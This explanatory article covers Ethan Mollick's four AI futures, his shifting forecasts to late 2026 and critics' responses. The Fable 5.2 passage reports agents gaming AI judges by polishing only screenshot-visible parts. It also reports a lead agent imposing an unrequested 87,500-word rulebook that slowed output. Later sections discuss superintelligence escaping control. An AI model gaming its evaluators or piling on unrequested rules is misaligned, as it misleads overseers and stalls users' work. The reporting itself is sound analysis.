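# Ethan Mollick's four futures for AI: As Good As It Gets, Slow Growth, Exponential Growth and The Machine God

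## What are the four futures, and what does each assume?

Ethan Mollick's four futures are scenarios for how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop after 2024. In As Good As It Gets, AI stops improving. It improves slowly in Slow Growth, keeps up the fast pace of the early 2020s in Exponential Growth, and overtakes humans in The Machine God. Mollick describes them in the last chapter of *Co-Intelligence: Living and Working with AI* (Penguin Random House, 2024), a book for general readers. He is an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he runs the Generative AI Lab and studies how AI is changing jobs, start-ups and teaching.

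Mollick presents the four futures in the ninth chapter of *Co-Intelligence*, "AI as Our Future", which starts on page 193 and fills fewer than twenty pages. Most of the book is about the present, with earlier chapters on AI as a coworker, a tutor and a coach. *Notebook for Co-Intelligence Living and_ (Z-Library)*, one reader's page-numbered highlights, contains many of the ninth chapter's sentences. Several other readers have published summaries, which match closely on the first three futures but differ on the fourth.

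### The technology Mollick started from

In his June 2026 post *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick looked back on the book as one about chatbots and earlier AI models. Those chatbots were large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Mollick compares the result to a very elaborate version of a phone's autocomplete. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model works through billions of words, predicting the text and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine which tokens are more likely to follow. This takes months on expensive chips, and Mollick put the cost of the more advanced models at over $100 million. In fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to produce more of what the raters liked. Because the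 finished model stores patterns rather than documents, it can produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

AI's abilities were already startling in some areas. Mollick reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when he wrote, scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the 10th. In an idea-generation contest he describes, ChatGPT produced 35 of the 40 ideas that judges rated best. But when consultants used AI on a problem with misleading data, only 60 to 70 percent got the right answer, compared with 84 percent of those working without AI. Mollick calls this uneven boundary the jagged frontier. AI does well at some hard tasks and badly at others that look no harder, and nobody can tell which are which without trying them.

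The fourth future involves artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. According to Andrew Clark's summary, also titled *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as smart, capable, creative and flexible as a human. Other writers define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. In Mollick's scenario, one or more AGIs work around the clock to make themselves more intelligent until they invent it.

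### As Good As It Gets

In As Good As It Gets, the models of early 2024 are about the best anyone will ever have. Either developers reach a technical limit, such as running out of text to train on, or governments stop them. Mollick calls the legal route "slightly more possible" than the technical one, though he sees no international consensus that could support a global ban. He thought the scenario unlikely but described it because most people and organisations are planning for it, a reason Erickson highlights in chapter notes also titled *Co-Intelligence*.

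Even if AI stopped improving, many of its effects would be still to come, and the worst of them concern trust. People could already not distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Mollick expects the online information environment to become "completely unmanageable", with fact-checkers overwhelmed by fakes. He also doubts the technical remedies. AI systems are unreliable at detecting AI-written content, and Lim (2024), in *Book Review. Mollick, Ethan (2024). Co-intelligence*, reports that Mollick is just as pessimistic about watermarking, which hides an identifying signal in generated material. People could return to mainstream news organisations to judge what is true, or they could split further into tribes, each believing what it likes and dismissing the rest as fake. Mollick finds the second much more likely because it continues a trend older than LLMs.

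Chatbots would also become more compelling without any advance in the underlying technology. In an earlier chapter, Mollick predicts that companies will tune LLMs for "engagement", as social networks do with their timelines. He thinks some people may come to choose AI companionship over human companionship. At work, AI would change many tasks, especially in highly paid creative and analytical jobs, but mostly by taking over the tedious parts and improving what people do with the rest. Lim mentions that Mollick does foresee job losses in translation.

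Even if AI stopped improving, it would keep causing large changes, because adoption lags invention. Mollick classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that touches every industry, like steam power. Such technologies usually spread slowly because they need other inventions around them. The internet began as ARPANET in the late 1960s and took nearly three decades to reach general use. But Mollick warns against taking comfort from this precedent. Policies that assume people can easily contain the changes are unlikely to work, and he argues that treating AI as an ordinary technology, with decades to adapt, would lose much of its benefit. For this future, he advises starting to adapt to the AI that already exists.

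### Slow Growth

In Slow Growth, AI keeps improving at a pace institutions can keep up with. Clark and Erickson both give the rate as 10 to 20 percent a year, as does *Co-intelligence*, a review by Jain, the founder of the data-science site Analytics Vidhya.

Mollick gives several reasons why the fast growth of the early 2020s might slow. Models were growing about tenfold a year, and if costs rose at the same rate, a $100 million training run would become a $100 billion one in three years. LLMs might also have a ceiling, and Erickson notes that Mollick cites Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, for this view. Mollick also mentions an estimate that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and academic articles, by 2026. He notes, however, that researchers were studying whether models could learn from their own output, as chess programs do by playing against themselves.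 Regulation could slow growth as well.

In Slow Growth, the harms of the first future still arrive, and some get worse. Mollick describes phone calls in the voices of relatives who seem to need bail money, and incompetent criminals and terrorists whom AI makes more effective. But governments and companies have time to write rules for using AI and build systems that verify who is speaking, as Mollick would have them do. Meanwhile, AI characters become common in games, and AI therapists and business chatbots come to seem normal. Tasks change more than jobs do, and the economy creates more jobs than it destroys. One reason to expect this appears elsewhere in the book, where Mollick asks what would happen if an AI could replace a doctor overnight. Patients might refuse to see it, liability would be unclear, and someone would still have to train the interns.

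The most hopeful part of the scenario is about science. Research has been getting less productive, and Mollick cites a "convincing, and depressing paper" that found the pace of invention falling in every field from agriculture to cancer research. Erickson puts the decline at a halving every 13 years, or about 5 percent a year. Mollick attributes it to the burden of knowledge. New scientists have to learn more than earlier ones did before they can contribute, so half of all pioneering contributions now come after age forty. The volume of publication makes the problem worse, because researchers in crowded fields cite new work less and keep returning to already famous papers.

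AI might help because scientists have too much to read. According to Mollick, researchers have shown that software can pick out the most promising directions in a field by analysing its past papers, so even a slowly improving AI could speed up discovery in other fields. This is much more speculative than the prediction about fake phone calls. Choosing a better question saves scientists some time, but they still have to run the experiment, and finding the right papers is only part of the training that makes them wait until forty.

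### Exponential Growth

The third future, Exponential Growth, assumes mainly that the existing trend in AI progress continues without slowing. In Clark's summary, AI becomes hundreds of times more capable within a decade. Jain adds a flywheel effect, in which AI helps develop the next AI, a process usually called recursive self-improvement.

The two middle futures, Slow Growth and Exponential Growth, differ in how quickly capability doubles. At 10 percent growth a year, it doubles in a little over seven years and grows 2.6-fold in a decade. At 20 percent, it doubles in just under four years and grows about sixfold in a decade. Growing 200-fold in a decade requires 70 percent a year, with a doubling about every 16 months, and growing 900-fold requires a doubling nearly every year. Jain and Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* both call the slower path linear, but any steady percentage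 compounds, so both futures are exponential in the mathematical sense.

The percentages are also less exact than they look and are best read as a sense of pace, because capability has no natural unit. For example, a model in the 90th percentile on the bar examination cannot become 20 percent better on that scale. Mollick does report tenfold annual growth, but in the size of models, from which he infers that their abilities are improving too.

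At the faster pace, dangers grow too quickly for institutions to handle. AI-driven hacking and influence campaigns multiply, and people may use AI to develop dangerous pathogens or chemicals. As a concrete case behind the last fear, Christopher Wink notes in *Living and working with AI*, Mollick's book describes Coscientist, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used to show that AI could run a laboratory. Mollick thinks such systems let amateurs and isolated labs do research that used to be beyond them.

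People might then need AI filters to protect them from AI-made misinformation, but these could isolate them further in information bubbles. Governments also use AI, and Mollick warns of "AI-tocracy", in which pervasive surveillance gives both dictatorships and democracies more control over their citizens. He compares the result to cyberpunk fiction, with authorities and hackers using AI to fight each other. Erickson was surprised that Mollick doesn't mention the military here.

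AI companions become good enough that they could reduce loneliness but also create new kinds of isolation. Mollick suggests they might even help people achieve goals they couldn't reach before. He is more confident about the benefits to business and research. Work that would have taken years takes days, which makes new kinds of business possible, and economists can do more focused research once AI handles their programming and grant-writing.

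The largest change is to employment. Mollick writes that robots and autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out a goal with little supervision) could "drastically reduce the need for human work while expanding the economy". Shorter working weeks and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of employment, might follow. He admits that the adjustment is hard to imagine, since so much of life is organised around a job. The long decline in working hours, which has slowed since 1980, is a partial precedent. Mollick points out that nobody wants to return to six days a week in a Victorian factory, and that people may one day feel the same about five days in a cubicle. The comparison is limited because factory workers who gained a free Saturday kept their wages for the other five days, whereas in this future wages themselves are in doubt. The basic income therefore matters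 more than the leisure. Mollick asks people to rethink work and income, and to consider how they would fill their time.

This future only extends to the point where people are still in charge of the machines, however capable the machines become. Mollick describes its robots and agents as "monitored by humans".

### The Machine God

The first three futures differ in how fast AI improves. The fourth, The Machine God, is defined by the level AI reaches, which is above that of its makers. Mollick writes on page 207 that in this scenario "human supremacy ends." Exponential Growth could turn into The Machine God if the growth went on long enough.

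Readers disagree about what has to happen in the Machine God scenario. Erickson says AI becomes sentient, meaning able to have experiences of its own, while Jain describes superhuman intelligence or sentience. Wink says AI truly reaches AGI, and Clark says it reaches and then surpasses human-level intelligence. *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* mentions only the "end of human dominance".

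The book's reasoning requires AGI but not sentience. Mollick's second chapter gives the steps: AI matches humans, it works without rest on improving itself, superintelligence results, and humans become obsolete. Each step depends on what the AI can do, not on whether it feels anything. In his best-known illustration, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paper clips kills everyone to use their atoms, and it needs no feelings about people to do so. Elsewhere Mollick treats sentience as a separate question, predicting that people will treat AI as a person "even if AI never truly reaches sentience". AGI alone is not quite enough, though, because an AI that only equalled humans would be a rival, and human supremacy ends only when AI surpasses them.

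After that he predicts very little. A superintelligence might solve human problems and greatly improve life, or it might regard humanity as irrelevant. Mollick says that what happens then is "literally unimaginable to us". He connects it with the singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them, and credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. The only number for the danger is in the second chapter. According to Clark's summary, AI experts put the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of living humans by 2100 at 12 percent.

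Mollick offers little practical advice for living under a machine god and soon turns back to the futures in which people still have decisions to make. Much of his advice on what to do beforehand is in the second chapter, where he calls for companies, governments, researchers and civil society to agree on norms for developing AI. He ends the ninth chapter with "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story. Used well, AI can produce small, local ones, such as tedious work that becomes rewarding or a student who had fallen behind and catches up. The losses could be local too, and may fall hardest on poorer people in developing countries as jobs shift. Mollick tells readers to aim for the happy turn, "lest our inaction makes catastrophe inevitable".

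### The four futures compared

| Future | Assumption about capability | Causes | Main consequences | What Mollick advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Good As It Gets | Stops near the level of early 2024 | Technical limits, or a legal halt | Trust in online information collapses; AI mostly complements workers | Adapt to the AI that already exists |
| Slow Growth | Rises 10 to 20 percent a year | Training cost, limits of LLMs, scarce good text, regulation | Tasks change more than jobs; science may speed up | Use the time to write rules and verify identity |
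| Exponential Growth | Rises hundreds of times in a decade | The trend continues; AI helps to build AI | Hacking, surveillance and AI companions spread; much less need for human work | Rethink work and income, including shorter weeks and basic income |
| The Machine God | Reaches AGI, then surpasses humans | AGI improves itself into superintelligence | Human supremacy ends, with results from rescue to extinction | Agree on norms beforehand; attend to choices people still have |

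## Which future did Mollick expect, and what does he say now?

In 2024 Mollick expected either Slow Growth or Exponential Growth, the two middle futures. He has since moved towards Exponential Growth, and in November 2026 he called a new model "almost" AGI. He gave no probabilities for any of the four, so we have to infer his view from what he has called likely or unlikely, and how that changed from post to post.

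### The ranking in 2024

*Co-Intelligence* treats As Good As It Gets as unlikely. Knowledge at Wharton reports that, in a Wharton webinar about the book, Mollick also considered an existential threat from AI unlikely, but he included The Machine God because "enough serious people" were worried about it. He thought Slow Growth and Exponential Growth were the most likely futures. He didn't choose between them, although they imply very different rates of growth.

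Mollick restated the four futures in mid-2024 in *Confronting Impossible Futures*, a post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He gave them plainer names: a capabilities plateau, linear growth, exponential growth and AGI. He wrote that all of them "remain in play", though he again called a complete halt unlikely. He described AGI as a vague term for AI that outperforms humans at every task. Forecasts of its arrival were too far apart to support a single plan. Insiders at AI companies spoke of five years or less, while prediction markets suggested 2033. Computer scientists in a 2023 survey gave an average date of 2047, with a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2027.

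Mollick expected growth mainly because of the history of computer chips. His first academic paper was about Moore's law, the pattern by which chips have doubled in density about every two years since the 1960s. He concluded that the law described a process rather than a particular technology. The whole industry treated the next doubling as a target, so many groups looked for ways to reach it. Outsiders saw the trend but not the failed attempts. Moore himself had based his prediction partly on a technology called CCD, which failed. Mollick thought AGI could be the same kind of target for the AI labs, so capability might keep rising even if LLMs stopped improving.

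Mollick's own post contains a reason to doubt the comparison. Chipmakers could count the components on a chip and knew when they had doubled them, but nobody can measure how far today's AI has come toward AGI, or be sure that there is a path to it. A shared target attracts money and talent, but it can't guarantee that further progress is possible.

Mollick advised planning for all four futures. He recommended scenario planning, in which an organisation works out how its strategy would have to change in each of several possible worlds. Few organisations were doing anything like this for AI, even those that planned a decade ahead for recessions and elections. He blamed this partly on the debate about superintelligence, where the choice was between salvation and doom. "Who can plan for a machine god?" he asked. He thought that people who saw superintelligence as the only future to plan for would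 not plan at all. Most of the people he met had also used only older models, and hardly anyone in his audiences had spent the ten or so hours he thought necessary to understand the newer ones. Since scenario planning takes a long time to learn, he offered readers a customised version of ChatGPT to lead them through it.

### Why a halt would still bring disruption

The same post makes the book's argument that AI would keep causing disruption even if it never improved again, an argument Mollick has continued to use. Businesses had barely begun to build the existing models into their work. AI was already affecting jobs and changing how students learned, and criminals could use it to send targeted phishing messages in bulk. Organisations therefore had decisions to make even in As Good As It Gets. This is a strong argument for planning because it doesn't depend on any forecast. A company that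 doubts every prediction about AGI still has to decide what its staff may do with the AI they have.

In *The Overhang* (September 2026), Mollick described a capability overhang, the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. He judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were already enough for "transformative impact in large sections of the economy", and that with proper guidance they could reliably do weeks of human work.

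In one playful example, he asked Fable to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's Milan library in 3D. It couldn't find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots, and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. In another, he asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his next book, and it built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D program that he hadn't known it could use. Mollick tests AI for a living and still discovered this ability by accident, so most users are probably unaware of much that AI can do.

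These projects are much weaker evidence about the economy. Mollick picked tasks he liked, knew the material well enough to see the mistakes, and asked for second versions when the first ones were wrong. He says that none of the projects happened on its own. He therefore advises individuals, more than organisations, to bring AI their own deep and wide knowledge, taste and agency. But if using AI well takes that much expertise, the overhang may close slowly.

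In the 2024 version of the argument, AI stops improving and organisations spend years catching up with it. *The Overhang* instead begins by stating that AI is "still on an exponential curve", which means that organisations are trying to catch up with AI while it keeps improving.

### From doubt to "I wouldn't bet on it"

At the start of 2025, researchers at the AI labs were saying that extremely capable AI was about to arrive. Mollick's *Prophecies of the Flood* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt them. They had capital to raise and share prices to support, confident predictions about technology have often been decades early, and LLMs still failed at simple tasks. Mollick also wrote that "We could have AGI right now and most people wouldn't notice", because organisations would take a long time to adjust even if the researchers were right.

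But he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the claims as hype. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that spends extra time working through a problem before it answers. It solved 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which no earlier AI had passed 2 percent. Mollick noted that 40 percent of the problems it solved were from the easiest tier. He had also tried a Google research agent that read 173 websites and wrote a 17-page report in a few minutes, which he found solid but a little shallow. He didn't endorse the labs' timeline, and he worried more that nobody was preparing even for the AI that already existed.

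He first used the phrase "Jagged AGI" that April, about o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Mollick says he doesn't know whether these models are AGI. He thinks they are a jagged form of it, "superhuman in enough areas" to change how people work and live but unreliable enough that people need expertise to tell where they can trust it. His uncertainty was partly about measurement, because a model's test scores can change dramatically with the wording of the questions, as he notes in *On Jagged AGI* (2025).

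His predictions became bolder during 2025. In July he told the radio station WBUR, in *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), that in the near future "everything will change all at once". In November, after arguing about statistical methods with an agent running on Gemini 3, he wrote that the chatbot era was becoming the era of the "digital coworker". He still thought the agent needed a manager, but he saw that job moving from correcting the AI's mistakes to directing its work.

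By March 2026, in *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick described a "rapid exponential improvement" with few signs of slowing. He allowed that AI might hit a wall, that organisations might absorb the changes gradually and that life might settle down, as it had with many earlier technologies. "But I wouldn't bet on it", he wrote. This is his clearest statement against the slower futures, but he was betting against a calm outcome as a whole, and a plateau in capability was only one part of that.

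Mollick illustrated what he expected with a single week in February. A research firm's fictional scenario about AI destroying established businesses moved share prices, the payments company Block announced layoffs of 40 percent and implied that AI was the reason, and Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon about the military's use of its models. Mollick admits that none of these events was quite what it seemed. For example, he thinks AI's role in the Block layoffs was probably greatly exaggerated. The week is better evidence of how nervous people had become about AI than of its effects.

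In the same post, Mollick wrote that recursive self-improvement was no longer science fiction and had become "an explicit item on the roadmap of every major AI company". In *Co-Intelligence*, this was the step that leads from AGI to superintelligence, and so to The Machine God. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company's engineers barely wrote code themselves any more, and OpenAI had described a new model as instrumental in creating itself. If AI systems could do most of the work of building their successors, progress would speed up further, "with an uncertain endpoint". Mollick added that too little computing power or data, the difficulty of the research, or a ceiling on what LLMs can do might prevent this. Most of his evidence here comes from the companies, which have the same reasons to exaggerate that he had warned about fourteen months earlier.

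In June 2026, when he announced the successor to his first book, Mollick said the period of that first book was over. Co-intelligence had meant a person prompting a chatbot back and forth, with the person at the centre. AI companies, he said, had always wanted systems that could work by themselves and outperform people at most economically valuable work. That goal had "felt distant" to him until the first real coding agents arrived in late 2025. He cited Anthropic's figures that AI wrote 80 percent of its code and that each developer was shipping eight times as much. A reader commented on the post that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, which is a fair objection to the second figure.

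Later that month, in *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, he went further and wrote that AI's capacity for real work was growing at a "better than exponential rate". Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this would mean the doubling time was getting shorter. He still allowed that the growth might end, writing "for as long as it lasts".

### *Co-Existence*

Mollick's second AI book came out on 20 October 2026. Penguin Random House describes it as a guide to living with machines that are "sometimes smarter than us". The book's website, *Co-Existence* (2026), calls it a field guide "written in, and about, a time before true AGI".

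Neither the publisher's description of the new book nor the website mentions the four futures by name, though the text may still refer to them in passing. The website lists the book's two big ideas as the jagged frontier and the exponential. *Co-Intelligence* offered four possible paths and asked readers to prepare for each, whereas the new book is about living on one of them.

According to the website, AI capabilities are growing exponentially, doubling every few months, and each doubling is bigger than all the earlier progress combined. The arithmetic is right, because going from 1 to 8 is a gain of 7 and the next doubling adds 8. Mollick uses this to explain why so many organisations have plans that suit only today's AI. An excerpt, *The Next Phase of AI* (2026), opens with the related problem of predicting AI progress. It describes a group of top forecasters who tried in 2022 to predict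 when an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. According to the website, AIs now win gold.

Mollick finished his draft in April 2026, and on publication day he released *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), which measures progress since his first book. "We are living in an exponential", he wrote there. He also described conjurers, a category new in *Co-Existence*, who summon agents, give them work and judge the results. His first book had centaurs, who divide tasks between themselves and AI, and cyborgs, who blend their own work with the AI's. Mollick considers conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but it carries new risks because people lose control over how the AI gets its results. He still sees a large role for people because small gaps in AI's abilities create a lot of work for humans, "at least for now".

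### "Almost" AGI

On 9 November 2026, less than three weeks after the book appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick had used it before the launch, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) he asked whether it was AGI and answered "almost". For this purpose he defined AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He noted that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

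Some of the results were at or near the level of an expert. From a single prompt, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it, although Mollick could find no public instructions for this. He also told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about coming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the test before the launch, so it doesn't show whether Fable can run the business it planned.

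The failures were mostly of taste and judgement. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The AI fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

His largest test went wrong in a stranger way, according to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). Fable directed teams of agents that built 328 small 3D worlds in two days. The quality was uneven and some ideas recurred (three teams separately made a cyclone of animals), so Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. The agents then required each new version of a world to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges, based on twelve fixed screenshots, and the teams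 soon learned to improve only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this, made the rules stricter and kept adding more without removing any. Within twelve days, it had produced a handbook of 204 sections and 87,500 words that Mollick had never asked for. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen, then recovered to more than thirty after he had a second group of agents review the process as consultants.

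A research paper that Fable wrote for him grew in the same way. Fable responded to each criticism by adding more analysis and cut nothing, so the paper reached 182 pages. Almost every project had AI critics and fact-checkers, but they only found and patched faults, and none checked whether the whole work had become too long or too dull. Mollick thinks a large part of being an expert is knowing when your own work isn't good enough, so this is a serious gap under a definition of general intelligence based on experts. He jokes that many people would also fail to qualify if creating a bureaucracy ruled them out. He accepts some of the blame, because "polish" was a vague instruction.

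All of this is one experienced user's judgement of tasks he chose himself. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, in a stricter test, none of six models, including Fable, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. The label "Jagged AGI" also covers a wide range of ability, since Mollick had already applied it to o3 and Gemini 2.5, which were far weaker. The bigger change is in the flaws he describes. In 2025 people needed expertise to find out where AI was unreliable. By late 2026, he says, the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and what remained was harder to define. In a commentary on the post, Stephen Downes (2026) quotes Mollick calling this phase exciting while wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long it will last.

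### Where he now stands among the four

Mollick doesn't rank the four futures again in these later posts, so any claim about which one he now expects is an inference. Exponential Growth is plainly the closest match. He says that AI is on an exponential, and his doubling "every few months" is much faster than anything in the book's third future. Even one doubling every six months, sustained for a decade, would multiply capability about a million times. He has also abandoned the central assumption of Slow Growth, that institutions can keep up. In *The Twilight of the Chatbots* he expects the gap between institutions and AI to widen for as long as the exponential continues.

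As Good As It Gets can no longer happen as Mollick first described it, because AI has improved so much since early 2024. AI could still plateau at a higher level, and he has never ruled that out.

Mollick's "almost AGI" is far from The Machine God, which needs AI that surpasses people in general. In mid-2024 he was using "AGI" for something close to that, but his 2026 definition requires only that AI match most experts at work done on a computer. He thinks Fable falls short even of this, since he started each of the projects himself and had to tell the AI when the results were bad. He takes the possible route to superintelligence more seriously than he did in 2024. But in a November 2026 interview, Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he was more concerned with jobs, schools and health care, and with policies that would encourage companies to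 use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

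## What have reviewers and critics said about the four futures?

Most reviewers recommended Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, a New York Times bestseller, to newcomers as a clear and practical guide, but few paid attention to the four futures. Rose's Wall Street Journal review, *Learning to Live With AI* (2024), never mentions them, and Lim summarises the book's last chapter without naming them.

The harshest comment on the four futures comes from Ridley (2024), a retired librarian at the University of Guelph. In *Ethan Mollick. Co-Intelligence*, a two-page review for the Canadian Journal of Information and Library Science, he covers them in a few lines and calls them "very shallow and unhelpful". He doesn't explain why, saying only that people in his own field would do better with four scenarios for 2035 from the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information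 (CNI). Erickson is milder. In his notes, he goes through the futures one by one, agreeing with some points and doubting others, but of The Machine God he writes, "There is not a lot to say here."

### One uncertainty or two

Ridley's complaint is easier to understand if you know how planners usually build scenarios, a method the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly described in 2026. A planner picks two important uncertainties and draws them as crossing lines, making four quadrants that each represent a different future. The planner then looks for a robust strategy, meaning actions that make sense in all four.

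For AI and jobs, O'Reilly first considered using the growth of capability and the speed of adoption as his two axes. He merged them into one, the size of AI's impact, because he thinks slow deployment now limits AI more than capability does. His other axis is whether companies use AI to do the same work more cheaply or to do more. If the impact is large, the same technology could lead to either of two outcomes. If companies mainly cut costs, the result is a "Displacement Crisis" of mass layoffs. If they mainly do more, he expects a "Great Transformation", with new industries and a hard transition for people whose old jobs disappear.

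Mollick varies how fast AI capability grows and attaches one set of social consequences to each rate. But whether Exponential Growth leads to a basic income, for example, depends on who owns the AI. If a few companies own it, they collect the money that used to go to wages, and paying everyone a basic income takes a government strong enough to tax them. If equally good AI is cheap and open to all, more of the gain could go to workers and small firms, but criminals would have the same AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, builds the five scenarios in its *Advanced AI possible futures* from roughly these two uncertainties: whether AI-automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and how concentrated the development of advanced AI becomes.

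The ARL/CNI scenarios are built on two uncertainties, which ARL describes in its later toolkit for using them as how far the design of AI anticipates society's needs and how far society adapts to AI. Neither is a measure of AI capability. According to ARL, more than 300 people contributed to the scenarios through focus groups, workshops and interviews. In one scenario, governments, universities and civil society have agreed on norms for privacy and openness, and most people understand AI well enough to trust it. In another, institutions adopted AI quickly and carelessly, the wealthy took most of the benefit, and trust in both government and technology companies collapsed. Each scenario includes questions for libraries and describes the working life of the same fictional foundation director.

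Ridley's alternative is clearly the better planning tool for a library director, because it focuses on decisions that people like her will make, whereas no library can change how fast AI improves. But none of its four worlds is about AI that stops improving, and even the most advanced one falls short of AGI. Someone who doubts that progress will last, or who fears extinction, would find those possibilities only in Mollick's list.

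### How the futures overlap

A more serious fault is that the four futures don't exclude one another, because the first three are rates of progress and The Machine God is a level that progress might reach. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence requires AI a thousand times as capable as the AI of 2024. It would arrive in about ten years if capability doubled every year, about 38 years if capability grew 20 percent a year, and about 73 years if it grew 10 percent a year. Slow Growth would therefore also end in The Machine God unless something stopped it first. Only As Good As It Gets rules this out, and only if progress never resumes.

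This makes it hard to say what anyone expects. Jain writes that he foresees "Scenario 3 or 4", which could mean that he is unsure which will happen or that he expects one to lead to the other. Anyone assigning probabilities to the four futures must first decide how to count a world that passes through two of them. Specifying a date would mostly fix the problem, because the question of which future will describe 2035 has one answer. The ARL/CNI scenarios are already set in that year.

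Human control is a second variable in Mollick's scheme, though he doesn't treat it as one. In a sentence that Wink copied into *Living and working with AI*, Mollick describes the second and third futures as worlds where AI is everywhere "but very much in human control". In his scheme, people keep control until AI surpasses them, but they could lose it earlier. In the ARL/CNI scenario called Autonomous AI, AGI doesn't fully exist, yet society has "knowingly and unknowingly given up increasing agency to AI", as infoDOCKET (2024), a library news site, summarised it. This scenario fits none of Mollick's four futures, because its AI falls short of a Machine God but people no longer supervise it as they do in Exponential Growth. It is also quite easy to imagine, since people would only have to keep delegating decisions for convenience.

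### What a simple list offers

The list is still useful to a general reader because its order separates what depends on further progress from what doesn't. Mollick discusses the collapse of trust in online information under As Good As It Gets, and Erickson wrote that he was "not sure why it is relevant to this scenario". It is relevant to every scenario, since Mollick thinks the AI of 2024 was enough to cause it. The ARL toolkit advises planners to look for "no-regrets" moves, which help whichever future arrives, and planners can find some quickly by looking at Mollick's first future. For instance, better checks on callers' identities would help a bank in all four futures.

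The list also suits a book for beginners because readers can quickly see where they disagree with it, without learning a planning method. Erickson, for example, accepts that regulators are unlikely to stop AI but is less sure than Mollick that AI will improve much. He suspects that LLMs have already used up the good text and that training them on worse text could cause "semantic pollution".

Ridley thinks the most valuable part of the book is its four rules for working with AI. One is to assume that the AI you are using is the worst you will ever use, which he praises for recognising the pace of change. That rule assumes AI will keep improving, contrary to As Good As It Gets, so he accepts a one-line version of Mollick's forecast while dismissing the longer one. "Shallow" is fair if the four futures are meant as a planning tool, because they leave out control and dates, but "unhelpful" is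 too strong for readers who had never considered that AI might stop improving, improve faster or overtake them.

### Mollick's case for looking past The Machine God

Ridley is tired of the paper clip story and doesn't ask for more about superintelligence, but other critics think Mollick passes over the subject too quickly. Mollick's main reason for treating it briefly is agency, people's power to affect what happens. He writes in the second chapter that a focus on apocalyptic events "robs most of us of agency and responsibility" (page 32, in a passage highlighted by the reader Sunil Dhaka). AI then becomes something that a handful of companies either build or don't, he argues, and only they and some senior officials have a say. In the ninth chapter he adds that this focus distracts from the more likely middle futures and from the "many small catastrophes" that AI can bring.

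Mollick's 2024 essay for Time helps explain what those catastrophes are. He cites a controlled study in which people using AI did work tasks better and in over 30 percent less time. Managers can use the time saved to cut staff or to get more done with the same staff. Mollick argues for keeping staff, partly because companies that do so can outcompete those that only cut, and because workers who fear for their jobs will hide what they have learned about AI. Leaders may also use AI to watch their employees, and teachers may use it in ways that leave some students behind. People in ordinary organisations make all these decisions, and Mollick warns that if they wait, others will decide for them.

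He made a similar case to WBUR in 2025. By November 2026, when Mills interviewed him for Axios, he was talking less about agency and more about attention. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said, but he thought it was "stealing all the attention" from "1,000 other things" that were already going to happen. This is more moderate than the position of *Nature*'s editors, who, as *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts, had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

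Some reviewers like Mollick's emphasis. Sakar and Nayak (2026), in *Co-Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Human Work and Learning*, approve of his paying more attention to institutions and everyday practice than to AGI. Rose opens with experts' estimate of a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and notes that biosecurity experts gave biological weapons only 3 percent. He then sets the subject aside because 2100 is more than 75 years away. But the estimate covers every year until 2100, so it doesn't show that the danger is distant.

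Mollick's appeal to the more likely futures has a similar weakness, because a small chance of extinction may deserve more attention than a large chance of layoffs. His approach to regulation also suits small catastrophes much better than large ones. In the webinar that Knowledge at Wharton reported on, he called for "fast regulations", which governments would pass as harms appear. That could work for voice-cloning scams, where regulators can learn from each case, but not for a superintelligence that escapes control, because the first harm might leave nobody able to respond.

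### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

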